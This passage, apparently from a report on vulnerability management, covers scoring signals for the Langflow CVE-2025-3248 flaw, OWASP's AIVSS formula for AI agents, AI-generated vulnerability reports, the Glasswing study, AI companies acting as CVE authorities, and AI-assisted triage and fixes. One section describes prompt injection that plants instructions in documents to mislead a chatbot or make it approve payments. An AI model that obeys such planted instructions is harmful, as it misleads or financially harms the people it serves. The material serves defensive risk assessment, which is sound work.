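| 7 April 2025 | the CVE record appeared |
| 9 April 2025 | another researcher published a working attack |
| 5 May 2025 | CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue |
| 26 May 2025 | deadline for US federal agencies |

Help Net Security's *RCE flaw in tool for building AI agents exploited by attackers (CVE-2025-3248)* (2025) describes the report, the fix and the working attack. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) gives the publication date and a CVSS score of 9.8, and NVD gives both KEV dates.

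A rule based on CVSS would have flagged the flaw first. If the record included its score from the start, Pellworth would have had a critical ticket on 7 April, four weeks before CISA confirmed the attacks. The ticket might not have stood out because, by Martinuz and Ceravolo's count, about 13 flaws a day had the same score in that period.

SSVC could have helped from 9 April, when its answer on exploitation changed to "proof of concept". The attack was easy to automate and gave total control, so SSVC's decision tree would have produced "Track*" for a system of medium importance and "Attend" for one of high importance. Pellworth might have had to answer the questions itself. CISA's answers in MITRE's *CVE-2025-3248* report active attacks, but they date from 15 August, more than three months after the KEV entry.

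KEV lists only vulnerabilities known to be exploited, so it could not have included this one before attacks were known. LEV would not have added anything either, because the first 30-day period had not ended by 5 May and LEV could not yet have been higher than EPSS.

It is unclear whether EPSS would have given the flaw a high score in April 2025. thrunt's *Langflow Missing Authentication Vulnerability* gives a score of 0.929 for 8 June 2026, and a GCVE entry from later that year gives 0.99959. Both scores come more than a year after CISA confirmed the attacks, so neither is evidence that EPSS predicted them. FIRST keeps its old daily scores, so readers can look up the one for April 2025.

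The team could have reached the right decision without any prediction. A stranger could take over the server without a login, and instructions for doing so were public. That was enough reason to upgrade immediately if outsiders could connect to Pellworth's copy from the internet, so this was the useful thing to check. Call graph analysis wouldn't have helped much, because the server itself exposed the vulnerable function to anyone who connected.

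Incomplete records can also cause triage errors. OpenCVE lists no fix or workaround for the flaw, although NVD links to the release notes for version 1.3.0. If Pellworth's connector relied on OpenCVE's fix field, it could mark the ticket "waiting for a fix" when one was already available.

Pellworth's deadlines depend only on severity, so it would make sense to add two exceptions. Any flaw listed in KEV should get the two-day limit, whatever its score. The same limit should apply to a flaw with a publicly available exploit in software that strangers can reach without logging in.

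### Prompt injection and AI agents

Most of these signals need a CVE ID. A prompt injection that no CNA accepts as a vulnerability will have no EPSS score, KEV entry or LEV estimate. Anyone can still calculate a CVSS score for it, but the result may be misleading.

The harm a flaw can cause depends on what the AI system is allowed to do. Instructions that an attacker plants in a claim document may produce a wrong answer if Pellworth's chatbot can only answer questions, but they could cost Pellworth money if the chatbot can approve payments. The organisation that scores a flaw for everyone can't know which tools each company has connected to its AI system.

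CVSS also has no place to record how often an attack works. An attack on a model may work once in 20 attempts, and that rate can change when the provider updates the model. CVSS has an optional part for changing conditions, but *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) points out that somebody has to update it by hand.

OWASP has proposed a scoring system for AI agents called AIVSS, and Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current version to 19 March 2026. It starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and adds points for what the agent can do. The scorer gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten factors. They include acting without human approval, using powerful tools, keeping a long-term memory, behaving unpredictably and working with other agents. The formula is:

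increase = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat

AIVSS = (CVSS + increase) × mitigation

The threat value is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if a demonstration exists and 0.5 if nobody has reported an attack. The mitigation value is 1 for weak protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong protection.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker uses prompt injection to change an online assistant's goal little by little, so that it gives inaccurate results. The CVSS score is only 2.1, which is low. With a factor sum of 6.5 and a published demonstration, the increase is:

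(10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 ≈ 4.98

With weak protection, the final score is 7.1, which is high. Most of that comes from the agent's abilities, so OWASP recommends limiting those abilities instead of focusing on the technical flaw. Pellworth's team would then get a ticket to remove a tool or require human approval, which is more useful than waiting for a fix that may never come.

This improves on an earlier formula, described in Lakera's *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS*, that averaged the CVSS score and the agent score. Averaging could make a severe flaw look milder just because the agent had few abilities.

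The new formula, AIVSS, is little help to a team that has to choose between OWASP's ten examples. It rates seven as critical and the other three as high, whereas CVSS rates only three as critical. OWASP also tells users to treat scores in the same band as equal, which creates even more ties than CVSS does.

The mitigation value can instead pull the final score below the CVSS score, which OWASP describes as the minimum risk. Strong protection has a value of 0.67, which limits even the worst flaw to 6.7, or medium. OWASP calls this value provisional and plans to adjust it when it has data from real use. Until then, a company that is too optimistic about its own filters could lower a critical ticket by two bands.

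Westcott (2026), in *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks*, doubts that most companies can use AIVSS. It requires a detailed understanding of the agent, which its developer usually has but the company that installs it may not. The scores also need frequent updates. OpenAI's coding agent Codex had 555 stable releases between January and mid-July 2026. If only 3% of them changed the risk, a company would have had to recalculate each score about 17 times.

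Westcott works for Spektion, whose tool for monitoring running software competes with this kind of scoring, but the point about updates is convincing. Westcott's claim that AIVSS needs a published CVE is less convincing, because the formula needs only a CVSS 4.0 score, and OWASP's examples calculate one for imaginary attacks that have no CVE ID.

OWASP is also working on an SSVC decision tree for AI agents, which may suit a company like Pellworth better. The team could already adapt CISA's tree by rating a chatbot as highly important if it can approve payments without human consent. A prompt injection demonstrated on the current model would then get at least "Attend" if attackers could automate it. Removing the chatbot's permission to approve payments would be a reasonable first fix.

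## AI-written reports, AI triage and AI-written fixes

Most tickets in Pellworth's queue start with a report that somebody sent to a maintainer or a CNA. AI models now help find the flaws or write the reports in many of these cases. They also help people sort the reports, and some companies let a model write the fix. A wrong fix is riskier than a wrong report, which wastes a volunteer's time, because the fix can end up on a company's servers.

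### What maintainers and CNAs reported

On 30 July 2026, the CVE Program (2026) held an online forum about AI and the discovery of vulnerabilities. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered. Hundreds answered questions about their work, and they largely agreed that AI had increased their workload. Some said they now received at least ten times as many reports as before. Respondents complained of duplicates, false alarms, ordinary bugs presented as vulnerabilities, and reports that ignored whom a product is designed to trust.

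Automation had helped some attendees. Researchers were generally positive about it, and others used AI to draft CVE records, reproduce flaws and translate messages. Open-source maintainers tended to report little reduction in manual work. They still have to read what a model finds, even when it can save a researcher hours of searching.

Bad reports have also become harder to recognise. Several attendees said that obvious nonsense was disappearing and that reports now looked professional even when they were wrong. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a survey of research, explains that good writing used to be a sign of careful analysis, so staff could reject bad reports quickly. Now they have to investigate a polished report to find out whether the flaw exists. Stig Palmquist, who spoke for the Perl package archive CPAN, added that AI-written reports are often so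 long that even the correct ones take more time to assess. Similar complaints led Apache to refuse reports from huntr.

These findings come from a poll of people who chose to attend an event about the problem. The largest group, 31%, mainly evaluated reports, assigned CVE IDs or coordinated disclosure, which are the jobs that a flood of reports burdens most. The organisers called the poll a beta test and planned a broader survey. A minority had noticed no meaningful change, and some said the demonstrations attached to reports were improving. The poll is good evidence that triage teams are under strain, but it can't establish what share of AI-written reports are wrong.

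*Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) uses a method better suited to that question. It traces public bug reports from discovery to repair, records what part AI played, and judges validity from the maintainers' responses. It treats validity separately from completeness, because a report can contain everything a maintainer asks for and still describe a bug that doesn't exist.

The volume is already affecting the records that scanners read. In August 2026, the CVE Program's Board discussed a CNA that had put several vulnerabilities into one CVE record, partly to save work. Pellworth's connector uses the CVE ID to tell flaws apart, so dismissing one flaw in such a record would hide the others. According to the CVE Program's minutes, the Board planned in September to change the relevant rules from "should" to "must" and to prepare penalties for CNAs that don't comply.

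### Whether more records mean more risk

Jerry Gamblin, whose forecasts of CVE totals appear earlier and who now works at Empirical Security, gave a talk called "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled" at the forum. Gamblin argued that the CVE list exists to give flaws names, that it grows partly because more organisations look for flaws and record them, and that few of those flaws need urgent action. Gamblin concluded that companies should judge their security by attacks and repairs, and that talk of a "tsunami" of vulnerabilities only pushes managers into bad decisions. Robert Hansen of Rude Evidence similarly said that the number of published flaws is growing much faster than the number attackers use.

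Both could be right about attacks, and Pellworth's workload could still rise. Any record that matches installed software opens a ticket, whether or not anybody exploits the flaw, and somebody has to close the ticket. Cian Heasley of Acumen Cyber told IT Pro that a larger and cleaner CVE feed "doesn't make anyone's patching backlog smaller".

### The Glasswing study

Project Glasswing provides some measured evidence on both points. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was far better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares 13 of these organisations, including Microsoft, Google, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself, with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from its models. The comparison covers October 2025 to September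 2026 and assumes that, without Glasswing, disclosures by the two groups would have grown at the same rate.

| Measure | Result for the Glasswing firms | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Published vulnerabilities | up about 120%, or 36 more per firm each month | Chinese firms |
| High-impact vulnerabilities | about two and a half times as many | Chinese firms |
| Published vulnerabilities, to May 2026 only | up about 40% | 26 large non-Chinese firms |
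| Share exploited within a month | down 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% | Chinese firms |
| Number exploited within three months | no clear change | 26 large non-Chinese firms |
| Time to fix flaws that outsiders reported | no slowdown found; one of more than 13% is unlikely | other vendors |

The wide gap between the two estimates for published vulnerabilities probably comes mostly from their dates. The second comparison stops in May, because Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access in June and some of the 26 firms may have been among them. The increase relative to Chinese firms was also modest in the first two months of access, and became much larger later in the summer.

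A batch release of old reports doesn't fully explain the extra records, because the typical time between reserving a CVE ID and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22. The firms' own teams found about 32 published flaws per firm each month, up from four. Flaws such as missing permission checks, which no automatic test can confirm, rose about as much as memory errors, which a model can confirm by making a program crash.

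The results on attacks partly support Gamblin. The share of flaws that were exploited fell because the firms published many more flaws while the number exploited stayed about the same. But the counts are small, at about 6.5 exploited flaws a month across all the Glasswing firms, so they rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise. Mosk calls the fall in the share suggestive but not established.

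There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic chose the firms, and they are much larger than most of the Chinese firms, which also follow different national rules for publishing flaws. Mosk could observe when a vendor released a fix but not when customers installed it, so the study doesn't show whether companies like Pellworth became safer. Large technology firms also have security teams that a volunteer project lacks.

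Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and estimated that a researcher who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in code from other non-Chinese vendors. Part of the 57% drop may be the continuation of an earlier decline. If some of these researchers turn to open-source AI packages, they could replace a little of what was lost when huntr closed, but they would also give small projects more reports to read.

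### Findings that have not become records

Published records cover only a small part of what the models find. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* gives Anthropic's figure of at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities that Glasswing partners found between April and July. That figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, who by then included many more organisations than Mosk's 13. Some of the flaws were probably in code used only inside a company, so they would never get a CVE ID.

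Anthropic (2026) publishes more detailed counts for its own search of open-source software. They cover findings from November 2025 to 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---:|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after this review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
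| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. The contrast with the complaints at the forum comes partly from how each side counts. Anthropic's figure includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code. A maintainer could reasonably regard both as noise. Anthropic also pays specialists to reproduce each flaw before the report goes out, a step few people take when they paste a model's answer into a form.

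Anthropic acknowledges that the 3,225 reports sent without that review may contain false positives. Some maintainers ask for unreviewed reports, and *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a scanner that sends them to open-source projects that opt in. That seems fair for a project with time to check the reports, provided it can also opt out.

Maintainers had fixed only about 12% of the reported flaws, though many of the reports were probably recent. Anthropic counted 733 CVE and GitHub identifiers, so at most one in seven of the reported flaws had an identifier. Some maintainers release a fix without publishing an advisory. Pellworth's scanner can't open a ticket for such a fix, but Dependabot's version updates could still install it, so routine upgrades become more valuable as the number of silent fixes grows.

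### AI companies as CNAs

In April 2026, CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik said that AI companies should be better represented in the CVE Program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). The program then designed a pilot for frontier AI companies. Cybersecurity Dive reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have joined and are temporarily allowed to assign CVE IDs to flaws their models discover in certain software. OpenAI was already a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for its own products.

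The pilot adds requirements to the normal CNA rules. A participating company must have reproducible evidence of the flaw, and a person must validate it. Before assigning an ID, the company also has to check who is responsible for the software:

1. If the supplier is a CNA, the AI company may not assign the ID.
2. If the project's security policy names another CNA, the AI company must work with that one, unless restrictive terms make this impossible.
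3. If neither applies, the AI company tells the supplier that it can choose any CNA, and may act itself after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so.

LangChain's flaws should fall under the second rule because the project publishes its advisories through GitHub. The third rule could be hard on volunteers, since 72 hours can pass over a long weekend. Under the CVE Program's text, the AI company can then publish the record as well as assign the ID. A separate requirement is that companies notify maintainers first and avoid exposing users to unfixed flaws, so a company that published after three days without a fix would need a good reason.

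The records should suit some scanners better than others. A participating company has to identify the product by its code repository or download address and give the affected versions, preferably as ranges. That is close to what OSV.dev needs to convert a CVE record. The required information doesn't include the package's PyPI name, so Pellworth's scanner would still have to wait for GitHub's staff to add it.

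One instruction is meant to keep trivial findings out of the list. The AI company should not assign an ID if strangers could reach the flaw only in an installation that the supplier doesn't support or that lacks "meaningful real-world security relevance". This makes sense for a model that can produce thousands of technically correct findings about setups nobody uses. But read literally, the instruction would have excluded the Ray flaw, because Anyscale never supported opening a cluster to strangers, although many users did. It would be safer to exclude only installations that are both unsupported and rare.

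The CVE Program does not appear to have published results from the pilot as of early December 2026. Anthropic's 230 CVE records are not a measure of the pilot's results, because they include findings from before it began. In August the Board said it would track feedback through a public issue list on GitHub. It also asked a small group to examine scope, duplicates and credit, according to the CVE Program's minutes. The pilot lasts six months, so the formal review will probably happen in early 2027.

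### AI triage step by step

Suppose Pellworth publishes its ticket connector as open-source software. A stranger claims in a six-page report that the `merge_aliases()` function lets an attacker run code. Pellworth could use AI and ordinary programs to check the report in stages.

Reports written with AI sometimes cite files and functions that the project has never contained. The easiest check is to search the stated version for them, which an ordinary program can do in seconds. MINT, a triage framework that Jessy Ayala's team is developing, starts with this search. It then assesses the report's quality and severity against the project's own security policy and writes a summary for the maintainer, who makes the decision. Ayala, who led the studies of huntr reports described earlier, presented MINT at the forum, and the forum notes describe its design but include no test results. The search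 should reliably catch invented files and functions, but it can't catch a false claim about a real function.

The next step is to reproduce the flaw by running the report's demonstration in an isolated copy of the software. If the attack works, something is wrong, but the maintainer does not yet know whether it matters for security. If the report has no demonstration, a model can try to write one. In a benchmark of 898 real vulnerabilities that Mosk cites, Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 120. Newer models may well do better, and a full exploit is harder to write than a simple demonstration. Still, both models failed on more than four fifths of these real flaws, so a model's failure is a poor reason to reject a report.

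The third step is to look for duplicates. A language model can compare the report with older ones even if they use different words, but only if it has access to them. Ken Williams of Broadcom told the forum that companies often find a flaw themselves and then receive a report of it from an outsider months later. Silent fixes make duplicates harder to find because there is no advisory to compare with the report. Anthropic's public ledger lists a hash of each finding, a code calculated from the text, which lets Anthropic prove later what it had found. This doesn't solve the problem either, because two people who describe the same flaw in different words would produce different hashes.

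A project that receives many plausible reports also has to decide which to read first. *Learning to Triage Vulnerability Reports from Program Analysis* (2025) tested ways to rank reports from a program that searches code for flaws that could let attackers run code or commands, using 1,883 Node.js packages. Models learned to put the most serious reports first, and language models trained for the task were the best single method. The study recommends ranking as an optional step after the program's analysis. Its results may not carry over to reports written by people, who can exaggerate.

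Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA warned the forum that models often inflate severity scores when asked for a number, and may do better when they answer each CVSS question separately against its definition. Separate answers also make mistakes easier to find. If Pellworth's reporter overlooks that the attacker needs an ordinary account, an otherwise worst-case flaw scores 9.8 instead of 8.8, and the deadline under Pellworth's rules is two days instead of two weeks. A maintainer can check that one answer without redoing the rest of the calculation.

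Testing whether a model scores vulnerabilities well is hard because people also disagree on scores, as the inspectors found when they reviewed NVD. A fair test would compare the model with several people and count the disagreements on each question.

Choosing a CWE label is harder for models than recognising faulty code. Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University told the forum that models often identify the right family of weakness but choose the wrong member of it. The labels Okeke used as correct answers came from NVD and may contain mistakes, so some of the answers marked wrong could be right. CISA's doubtful label for the Ray flaw shows how such mistakes can happen. For now, a model could suggest three or four candidates and leave the choice to a person.

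A system that reads reports and advisories should treat their text as untrusted input, because a stranger may have written instructions into it. Galinkin also warned that models can fail without a visible error, so Pellworth should have a person read a sample of the reports that the system rejects. Otherwise, the system could reject reports of real flaws for months without anyone noticing.

### AI-written fixes

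Chris Nims of the bank Capital One told the forum that about 80% of the AI-written fixes under discussion needed no human changes. People at the company still review them all. Nims argued that engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw is exploitable than it would take to fix it, and that frequent releases let fixes reach customers quickly.

The 80% figure is promising, but it measures only whether reviewers changed the fix. A fix can pass review and later prove incomplete, or remove the flaw and break something else. The forum notes don't include how many fixes there were, how difficult they were or how many the company later reversed. Other attendees were less satisfied, and some described extra work on sloppy or incomplete fixes. Williams said a model can find a real vulnerability and still recommend a weak repair.

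The independent measurements described so far don't fill that gap. Mosk found that vendors fixed flaws as quickly as before, but didn't test whether the fixes worked or who wrote them. Mohayeji and colleagues found that developers never reversed the Dependabot updates they had merged. But Dependabot installs versions that the package's maintainers have already released, whereas a fix written by a model is new code that hasn't been through a release.

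Pellworth could collect its own evidence with little effort. Before merging an AI-written fix, the team would run the original attack and a few variations to check that they fail, then run the application's normal tests. It would also record how many fixes it had to reverse or repair within, say, 90 days. After a hundred fixes, that count would be more useful to Pellworth than another company's 80% figure.

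For a flaw in an open-source package, the best repair is usually still the maintainers' new version. An AI-written fix is most useful when there isn't one. But if Pellworth changes its own copy of version 1.2.3, the version number stays the same and the scanner keeps reporting the flaw. The team could give its copy a distinct version name and record a "fixed" VEX statement with the test result. It should also offer the fix to the maintainers, because otherwise their next release could bring the flaw back. At the forum, Christopher Robinson of the Linux Foundation asked companies that depend on open-source software to contribute patches and expertise, so that maintainers don't have to deal with newly discovered flaws alone.

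### Fixing everything or ranking first

Nims's argument conflicts with the advice of most other speakers, who wanted companies to rank flaws by the likelihood of attack and their own exposure. Ray Carney of Tenable pointed out that a company can't work out what to fix first from a CVE record. Hansen added that no company can give every published flaw equal attention. Each side recommended what suits it, since Tenable sells tools that help with ranking, and Capital One has a large engineering staff and releases software often.

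The disagreement depends partly on how long each job takes. If a company fixes everything, each ticket costs the time needed to review and install the fix. If it checks first, each ticket costs the time for the check, plus the fix for the share of tickets that apply:

fix everything = time per fix

check first = time per check + (share that applies × time per fix)

In the study by Shi and colleagues, people spent about half an hour on each case and found that 29.3% of the projects were affected. With those figures, fixing everything is cheaper if a fix takes less than about 42 minutes of staff time:

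30 ÷ (1 − 0.293) ≈ 42

An upgrade from langchain-core 1.2.3 to 1.2.5 probably takes less than that, and replacing an abandoned framework takes far more.

If one fix in 100 breaks something and the damage takes 40 hours to repair, that adds an average of 24 minutes to every fix. Fixing everything would then be worthwhile only if review and installation took less than 18 minutes. This is why the missing failure rate matters more than the 80%. The calculation also leaves out mistakes in the check itself. That omission favours checking, because a wrong "not affected" leaves a real flaw in place.

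Even a company that intends to fix everything has to decide what to fix first. Pellworth could install small upgrades as they arrive, without debate, if its tests cover them well. Before making larger changes, it would check whether the flaw applies. In both groups, it would still prioritize flaws with known attacks and flaws in publicly reachable software, and a person would approve any fix that a model wrote.
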